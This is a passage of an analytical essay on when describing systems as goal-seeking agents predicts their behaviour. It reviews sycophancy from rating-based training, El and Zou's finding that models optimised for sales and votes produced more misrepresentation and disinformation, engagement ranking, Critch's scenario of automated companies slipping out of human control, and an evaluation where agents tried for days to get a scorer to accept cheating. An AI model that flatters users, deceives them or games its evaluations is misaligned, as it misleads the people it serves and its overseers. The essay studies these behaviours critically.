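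We would expect a goal-seeking system to find a substitute when somebody blocks one route. Here the simpler explanation is that training reinforced any reply that got past the filter and pleased the user. Still, a developer who asked "what else would earn a good rating?" might have thought of the weather before it turned up in training. The agent description helps developers list what could go wrong, even if it adds nothing to a complete account of the ratings and the filter.

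The experiment is limited because its simulated users gave the kind of feedback the researchers feared, and because the action-advice setting was unrealistic by their own account. They argue that such feedback need not be common among real users, because the model can learn to target the few who give it. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. In a study from the same period, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human evaluators' judgments could make it better at convincing them that wrong answers were right.

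### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Competition between companies might make such problems worse. El and Zou (2025) studied this risk in *Moloch's Bargain*. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 name for systems that everyone dislikes but nobody can leave.) El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people then chose between two pitches, statements or posts.

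One training method taught the model to imitate the winning text. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both texts. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

In the table, the gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against its original version rose above 50 per cent:

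| Model, task and training | Gain (percentage points) | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales, imitation only | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, sales, with audience's thoughts | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales, imitation only | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Llama, elections, with audience's thoughts | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
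| Qwen, social media, with audience's thoughts | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media, with audience's thoughts | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, another model changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The abstract makes the trade-off between honesty and success look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deception, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version that gained 6.3 per cent in sales, deception rose by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures combine the votes won by Llama with the disinformation and populism of a different model, Qwen.

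Most of the problems were also rare, which the relative increases don't show. If the researchers checked one pitch per product, the 14.0 per cent rise meant about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose more, from about 17 to 49, an increase the abstract gives as 188.6 per cent.

Success and deception also did not always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Describing the model as trading honesty for success would mispredict both results. Both are consistent with training copying whatever the audience picked, including its accidental features, but that description would have to be more specific to predict them.

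El and Zou also showed pairs of sales texts to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. That 56.2 per cent is close to the 55.9 per cent from the simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But we can't tell from this whether people were responding to the false claims.

It is also less clear that competition caused the harm. During training, the winning text beat only another text by the same model, and no company lost customers to a competitor. A monopolist that trained a model this way could get the same result. Competition would matter if it made companies more willing to train their models this way, or less willing to stop, but the experiment didn't test either.

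### Ranking posts by engagement

Social networks ran a similar loop on real people for years before chatbots became popular. Their algorithms predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger over, and show those first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined how this worked on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

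The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because both sets came from the same moment, differences in what people had chosen to follow couldn't explain all the results.

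The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues reports the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts normally vary. Posts chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic posts.

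Participants didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them, but Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. "The algorithm gives people what they want" is therefore a good description if we judge wants by time spent, but a poor one for political posts if we ask people. Re-ranking the posts by what participants said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but possibly increased the share of content that agreed with the reader's existing views.

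This work also suggests a way to tell whether a loop aims at retention or engagement. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If so, a loop that aimed at retention would rely more on such surveys than one that adjusted to raise this week's clicks.

The same difference could arise with chatbots. Suppose a flattering version raises the share of new users who return after a week from 60 to 62 per cent, but also raises the monthly loss of those users from 5 to 7 per cent. A one-week A/B test would favour the flattering version, even though it would have fewer users than the candid version after two months. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help a company that wants to keep users, but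 wouldn't necessarily help users who are becoming too dependent on its product.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at how the engagement loop might sustain itself. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify values in the posts those users saw. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values in posts the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with their own (−0.15).

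Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but often replied to posts they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would have about two-thirds of the total weight if everything else counted as much as a like. People who reply to posts they disagree with may therefore be shown more of them.

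Epstein and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication Republicans' values matched the promoted posts slightly. X could test the explanation by reducing the weight on replies for a random group of users. If the mismatch shrank and stayed small, a badly chosen weight would explain it without assuming that the loop was trying to make people angry.

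### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people spend too much time looking for the agent behind such outcomes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

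In his main example, which is much darker, companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production.

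Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than particular firms do. Critch doesn't call the process an agent because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it was worth. He recommends looking for the control loop that keeps the process on course. Critch thinks we need to focus both on the agents, by trying to give every company or AI system better goals, and on the process, by trying to reduce the competitive pressure.

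Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the story depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. A company whose AI served its shareholders well could automate and grow as fast as any other, then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders valued, including food and clean water. Competition explains why companies produce a lot but not why their owners never benefit.

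He also thought that companies could care about people at little cost. If everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of their income and you reinvest 95, he estimated, your share of the economy will fall by about half while the whole economy grows 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is only about a third.)

Critch answered that each board might knowingly give up some control. It could tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slowed the company down, while wishing every other board would stop doing the same. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day, while drifting from what they really want, is a central example of the failure that better training should prevent. They disagree mainly about whether it is easier to fix such systems one at a time or to get companies to agree on limits.

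A later reviewer of the post admired it but doubted that so much of the economy would always adopt the most efficient method. Several of the Texas electricity companies bid badly for years and stayed in business, which supports that doubt.

The GPT-4o case partly supports both Christiano and Critch. OpenAI withdrew the April update, which had broken the company's own guidelines, without any agreement among its competitors. That fits Christiano's view that one developer can fix its own system. But when GPT-5 seemed cold to many users a few months later, OpenAI made it warmer. The company maintained that this hadn't made the model more sycophantic, but the pressure to please users had returned, as Critch would expect. A different company would probably have faced the same pressure.

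### A test that could separate the descriptions

A company could run most of the test with its ordinary tools. Before it starts, someone should write down what each of the four descriptions predicts and with what probability. Staff would train pairs of model versions that differ only in whether user ratings count as a reward signal, randomly assign users to them, and follow those users for at least six months.

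The first comparison tests whether the finished model seeks approval or flatters out of habit. One group of users would tell it early in a conversation that praise annoys them and blunt criticism helps. A model that seeks approval should then become blunt, while one that flatters out of habit should keep praising their work. A model that follows instructions might also become blunt, so other users should reveal the same preference only through their reactions.

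The next change is to remove the ratings from training but keep launching whichever version does best in A/B tests. If flattery came only from training on the ratings, it should fall and stay low. If the whole loop selects for retention and flattery keeps users, flattery should gradually return over several releases, because the more flattering versions will still win the A/B tests. Adding a launch rule that rejects sycophantic versions should then prevent that return. OpenAI promised a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it said it would block launches over problems with a model's behavior even if A/B tests looked good.

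The company should also look for pairs of candidate versions where one gets better ratings and the other keeps more users. Suppose it finds 20 such pairs and approves the version with better retention 14 times. A description that assigned this choice a probability of 0.8 each time would score 14 ln 0.8 + 6 ln 0.2, or −12.8. One that assigned 0.8 to the version with better ratings would score −23.9. The retention description beats the ratings description, but it predicts the company's choices only slightly better than a coin toss, which would score −13.9. Perhaps cost or expert testers' opinions explain the rest.

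To test the growth description, we need a change in how the company earns revenue. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing used in each extra hour of chat, whereas one that sells advertising can earn more from that hour. If revenue growth drives the decisions, the company should more often choose versions that encourage long conversations when it depends on advertising. If staff just follow the A/B test results, the source of revenue should make little difference until someone changes what the tests measure.

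OpenAI launched only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, so collecting 20 useful pairs from public releases alone would take several years. The company could finish much sooner by including unreleased versions. Only the company has those versions, the weights on its reward signals, the A/B results, the records of how long users stayed and the notes from its launch meetings. An outsider can send the same hundred prompts to every released version and count how often it praises a bad idea. That would show whether flattery had returned, but not whether staff had rejected an even more flattering version that users preferred.

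## Objections to reading agency into systems without minds

Many social scientists distrust agent descriptions of anything larger than a person because they see no actions beyond those of particular people. Notes from an AI company's launch meetings, for example, would record that an engineer added a reward signal and a manager approved the release, but nothing that "the company" or "the loop" did apart from these people.

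### Only people act

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber held that only individual people act for reasons we can understand, and that a state or a company is a pattern in what people do. Social scientists call this view methodological individualism. Weber allowed that treating a society as a whole with functions can be a convenient way to begin an inquiry. He also noticed that officials and soldiers act on an idea of the state, so the idea affects events even though the state has no mind.

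In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster turned individualism into a practical demand that anyone who explains a practice by its benefits also say how those benefits keep the practice going. Marx had remarked that giving credit to able men without property strengthens the rule of capital, because they join the capitalists instead of opposing them. That might be true without explaining why banks lend to such men, since a bank may lend to them simply because they are likely to repay.

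Elster accepted such explanations only if they met five conditions. Suppose someone says that retail chains charge the same price in every branch because this protects them from price wars:

| Elster's condition | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| The practice produces the benefit | Equal prices make price wars rarer |
| The benefit is good for the group | The chains earn more |
| The people who keep up the practice don't intend the benefit | Managers just find one price list easier |
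| The group doesn't recognise the benefit or where it comes from | Directors credit their advertising |
| The benefit keeps the practice going through its effect on the group | Chains with varying prices earn less and close |

If the managers do intend the benefit, we can explain the practice by what they want, without a hidden function. The feedback in the last row is usually the hardest part to show. It is much easier to show that chains gain from equal prices than that chains without them close down.

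The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for an explanation of this kind before we know the mechanism. People could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before anyone understood natural selection. Elster answered that a practice and its benefit may occur together because something else causes both.

A forecaster can side with Cohen and do without a mechanism. If equal prices and few price wars have gone together for years, they will probably do so next year. But if a government starts to subsidise chains that would otherwise close, the mechanism matters. If equal pricing lasts because chains without it tend to close, it should gradually break down under the subsidy, whereas if it lasts because managers like having one price list, it will not change. Anyone planning the subsidy therefore needs to know the mechanism,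 as Elster asked. The mechanism can be closures for firms, differences in reproduction for wasps and training for chatbots. The claim that "the market resists rent control" has no mechanism behind it except landlords who gain by selling.

Individualists can also argue that if the members' choices were enough to bring about a company's price cut, the company's goal can't have caused it too. A similar argument seems to show that pain can't make anyone wince, because the state of the person's brain is enough. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, conclude that the principle behind this argument holds in some cases and fails in others. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference, so that the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't when it is absent. If the person's brain had been in a slightly different state,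 they might still have been in pain and winced, in which case the pain made the difference, not the exact brain state.

The same reasoning works for groups. Suppose a committee of seven decides by majority whether to cut prices, and five members vote yes. If any one member had voted differently, the result would have been 4–3 or 6–1 and prices would still have fallen. The majority therefore made the difference, though no single vote did. With a 4–3 vote, each of the four who voted yes would have made the difference as well, and a lobbyist trying to stop the cut would need to know who they were.

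Suppose a company cuts prices when at least four of the seven members of a committee vote yes. The fact that four voted yes can be a better cause of the price cut than facts about how particular members voted. But this doesn't show that the company has a goal, because the voting rule also explains the cut. For a goal to be the better cause, the company would have to respond to falling sales in much the same way whoever sat on the committee.

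*Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) describes an imaginary company, Acme, that makes industrial chemicals and is committed to being both profitable and environmentally responsible. When its board considers a new product, the directors vote for what follows from these commitments, whatever they would personally prefer. Employees then carry out the plan without necessarily agreeing with it or even knowing its purpose. "Acme wants X" therefore doesn't imply that any of its members want X.

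A forecaster who surveyed Acme's staff about their own wishes would predict its next product badly. But one who read the company's policies and assumed that staff do what their jobs require might predict it as well as anyone who treated Acme as an agent. Weber would probably have accepted the second forecaster's account, since it mentions only people and the ideas they act on. With enough knowledge of the members and their roles, an individualist can always predict as well as someone who treats the company as an agent. But gathering that knowledge may not be worth the effort for an outsider, or when the company's staff change every few years.

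### Reading the goal off the outcome

Acme's directors have a written policy to work from, but an outsider often has only the results and may be tempted to treat whatever an organisation achieves as its goal. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, coined the best-known slogan for doing this. In his address *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called it a basic dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought this a better starting point than assuming good intentions.

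The advice has a sound basis, because mission statements are easy to write and a forecaster who believed all of them would often be wrong. Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does* also quotes Beer as saying that there is no point in claiming a purpose that a system constantly fails to achieve. But some people take the slogan much further. The technology writer Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

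Taken literally, the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" makes the agent description worthless as an explanation, because the goal is inferred from the result and then used to explain it. A goal chosen this way can fit any behaviour. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan with examples. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose isn't to cure two-thirds of them. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide a year, but nobody runs them for that reason. He searched social media for better uses of the phrase and found that people mostly either praised it without applying it or picked a system's worst side effect and called it the true purpose.

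In the hospital example, "it tries to cure everyone and manages two-thirds" and "it aims to cure two-thirds" score the same as long as nothing changes, because both give each patient a two-thirds chance of being cured. The forecasts differ once a new drug could raise the cure rate to 80 per cent. Someone who thinks the hospital wants to cure people expects it to use the drug, and gives each new patient a chance of 0.8. Someone who thinks it aims for two-thirds expects it to reduce its efforts elsewhere, and keeps the chance at two-thirds. If 80 of the next 100 patients recover, the first forecast scores −50.0 and the second −54.4.

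A hospital that ignored a free and proven improvement would be evidence for the cynics. Alexander conceded something close to this in a follow-up (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025). Many readers had defended the slogan by arguing that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. He agreed that we should consider this but still objected to the slogan.

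Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of Beer's slogan), defends ordinary talk of purpose as a convenient summary. Most people who say a bus system is for transport don't know how many passengers it carries or how much it pollutes, and don't need to. Alexander also claimed he could predict Iranian intelligence better by assuming it was trying to keep Israeli agents out than someone who couldn't make that assumption, even though the agency often fails to keep them out. One reader answered that a forecaster would do better still by assuming the agency cares more about suppressing dissent, protecting its own bureaucracy and employing loyalists than about Israel.

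Both of these are agent descriptions, and a list of the agency's successes and failures wouldn't show which is better. It would help to know what the agency does when the goals conflict, for example when investigators suspect a well-connected loyalist of spying for Israel. If they usually protect him, the reader's ranking is probably right.

Aashish Reddy's reply to Alexander, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, points out that intentions don't give a clear answer either. An organisation's founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while its staff want promotions. Averaging these goals might produce one that nobody has. That is a good reason to look at behaviour, but the useful behaviour is how people respond when they learn of a result they could easily change. OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered users, so by Beer's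 slogan flattery was its purpose. Yet OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is better evidence of the company's goals than the flattery was.

### Seeing agents that aren't there

People may read goals into results simply because they find agents easy to see. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a flap like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many told a story about a fight or a chase. (Bossaerts and colleagues used a film of this kind in their work on forecasting prices.)

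An impression that the market is nervous or that a company is out for revenge seems unreliable, because people readily treat systems without minds as if they had them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) note that people have regularly treated bureaucracies, nations and even markets as intelligent agents with good or bad intentions. People do the same with software. In the 1960s, users of a simple therapy program named Eliza became attached to it although they knew it was a program.

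But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements themselves, and a student who expected the large triangle to chase the small one would often have been right. Their experiment shows how readily people use agent descriptions, but it can't establish how often those descriptions predict badly.

Studies of conspiracy theories come closer to measuring the mistake of seeing agency where there is none. In 2015 Robert Brotherton and Christopher French found that people who more often read an ambiguous action as deliberate were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Karen Douglas and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who attributed intentions and feelings to inanimate things also believed more of these theories. Both results are correlations, and believing that secret groups control events may itself lead people to look for intentions.

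Experiments that tried to produce the error have had mixed results. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that people who felt they lacked control saw more patterns in random images and suspected more conspiracies. In a series of experiments published in 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder failed to reproduce the effect on seeing patterns. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found no reliable overall effect of lacking control on belief in conspiracies.

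There are similar doubts about a popular evolutionary explanation, which says that people became prone to false alarms, especially under threat, because missing a predator was more dangerous for our ancestors than imagining one. When David Maij, Hein van Schie and van Elk tested this in 2019, threats did little or nothing to make people detect more agents. Expectations seem to matter more. Marc Andersen and colleagues asked people to look for beings in a virtual forest, and those who expected to meet one were much more likely to report one that wasn't there. A headline that says investors are "fleeing" could have a similar effect, as the experiments on stock-market metaphors suggest.

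A bias towards seeing agents doesn't affect how well an agent description scores on new data, but it means that first impressions should count for very little. Suppose an agent description would be the best predictor for 20 systems out of 100, and that people sense a goal in 18 of those 20 but also in 48 of the other 80. A system that seems to have a goal then has a 27 per cent chance of being one of the 20, up from 20 per cent before anyone looked at it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the forecasts. If the agent description then beats its rival by 3 nats on new decisions, the chance rises to about 88 per cent.

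Scoring can't completely remove the bias if the same person writes both descriptions. Someone who is sure that a company is vindictive is unlikely to put much work into a rival description in which its invoices go out late by accident.

### Who decided

Describing a system as an agent can help people predict what it will do and still help someone avoid blame. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement discounts. When he asked for the money, the airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer. A Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline had to pay, and remarked that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

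Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) object to any language that suggests generative AI thinks or intends. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, they argue that such language draws attention away from the developers, who chose to put engagement ahead of safety. Their examples include headlines about models that "lie" or "plot". They also describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son became delusional while using it. ChatGPT produced long passages of apparent self-criticism, which in their view only matched the language people use when they analyse errors. They recommend writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of saying that it changed its mind.

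*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that a model has more or less of, and that whoever counts as an agent can be held accountable. Companies may therefore have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, since blame can then pass from the developer to the model. Some languages, such as Samoan, can mark grammatically who actively caused an event, whereas English makes it easy to leave that out.

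Markets can also hide people's decisions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, recount William Cronon's history of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then buy grain of different qualities and mix in just enough good grain to sell it all at the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Telling a farmer that "the market pays less for this wheat" would have left out the elevator owner's part in setting that price.

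These critics are right about blame, but some also reject agent descriptions as inaccurate. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and markets, through which people use what others have learned. That comparison may be the best one for predicting how AI will change an office or a ministry, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what one model will do next.

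Farrell and Shalizi write that a finished language model isn't an optimiser, because the optimising happens while developers train it. They also cite work by Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If that holds generally, knowing a model's goal should help less in predicting its behaviour on long tasks than on short ones. But the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation spent several days trying to get a scorer to accept cheating, and it is hard to describe what they did without mentioning a goal. So whether to explain behaviour by goals has to be settled for each system and task, rather than by a rule about vocabulary.

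EPIC's recommended wording also has a drawback. "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" doesn't help anyone predict the next output, while "it agrees with whoever spoke last" does. A writer can help readers predict outputs and also show who is responsible by saying that the developer's training made the model agree with whoever spoke last.

Refusing to treat a group as an agent can also let people escape blame. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because they couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty of it. Pettit uses the disaster to argue that we need to hold companies responsible in their own right, since otherwise people could organise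 themselves so that nobody is to blame for great harm. In 2007 Britain created an offence of corporate manslaughter that is based on how a company's senior managers organised its activities as a whole.

Describing a company well as an agent doesn't show that it can deserve blame. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* uses Dennett's example of an apple tree that blossoms in late autumn because a small fire beneath it has tricked it into "thinking" it's spring. The tree and a chess computer are both intentional systems in Dennett's sense, but neither is a moral agent. On this view, writing moral rules into a company's procedures doesn't make the company a moral agent, just as programming a robot to behave well wouldn't make the robot one. The article concludes that social responsibility for companies is a political aim, which citizens should pursue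 through the rules of corporate governance.

An instrumentalist should accept that part of the argument. Fines changed how paper mills behaved, which is a reason to fine companies whether or not a company can be guilty. But although "the mill wants to avoid fines" successfully predicts what the mill does, a court can't use that to decide whether the mill's manager, directors or owners ought to pay.

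### When usefulness isn't enough

Some philosophers think that instrumentalism avoids the real question of whether a company is an agent at all. In a 2014 paper, Pettit rejected three ways of treating group agents as fictions: that calling a company an agent is only a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to one or a few individuals for whom the company's name is a convenient label, and that a good theory of society could do without group agents. One of his reasons is that a group that follows something like his straw-vote procedure makes up its own mind.

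If "Acme wants profit" still predicts what Acme does after most of its staff have left and its taxes have changed, it would be odd if nothing in Acme corresponded to the description. The instrumentalist has to concede that some arrangement of targets, budgets and habits keeps the company pursuing profit, whether or not an analyst finds it useful to mention. This commits the instrumentalist to a claim that could be false. For example, if regional managers cut prices only to earn their bonuses, an analyst who looked for an arrangement aimed at driving out a competitor wouldn't find one.

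In *Do Corporations Have Minds of Their Own?* (2017), Kirk Ludwig argues that they do not. He holds that statements about what a company does are really about people in roles that exist because others accept them. When Gregory Lee signed Samsung's apology for its phone, it counted as Samsung's because employees, customers and courts accept that a person in his position can speak for the company, and this did not require a separate corporate mind that felt sorry.

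Ludwig's and Pettit's descriptions of the apology would lead to the same forecast of Samsung's next recall, so comparing their log scores couldn't settle which is right. The instrumentalist must therefore grant Ludwig that predictive success isn't evidence of a mind. Ludwig's account may also predict better when people stop accepting the roles. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within a week. Someone who took the board's vote as the company's settled intention would have expected him to stay away, while someone who asked whether the employees accepted the board's authority would have been less sure.

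*Zombies Incorporated* takes a position between the two. It compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but experience nothing. Its argument begins with "standard agents", which have the same kind of psychology as humans:

1. If something is a standard agent, we owe it an important kind of moral concern.
2. We don't owe companies that kind of concern.
3. So companies aren't standard agents.

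The argument works only if we are more confident in the second step than in any theory that implies companies are like us. That seems reasonable, though a few philosophers, including Kenneth Silver, accept that companies matter morally in their own right. John Hasnas has argued that if Pettit is right about companies, and everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them, then companies ought to have the vote. Readers can accept that conclusion or take it as a reason to doubt Pettit.

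*Zombies Incorporated* still offers instrumental reasons to praise and blame companies. Treating them as if they were responsible, partly as a bluff, may improve their behaviour and serve our own interests. An instrumentalist will welcome this, but must also concede that Acme has no claim to survive just because it is useful to describe it as wanting to. If Acme closes, the harm is to its workers, customers, lenders and owners, and a government deciding whether to rescue it should count those people and not Acme itself.

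Björnsson and Hess argue that if a company can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires, it can also have, and not just mimic, states enough like guilt and indignation to count as a full moral agent. They admit that some readers will see this as a reason to reject their approach, which defines mental states by what they do and ignores how they feel. A forecaster could check their claim, because a company with a working equivalent of guilt should compensate people and change its procedures after a harm that no regulator or journalist has discovered. If it apologises only when caught and leaves its procedures unchanged, the forecaster could predict its next apology just as well by assuming that it protects its reputation.
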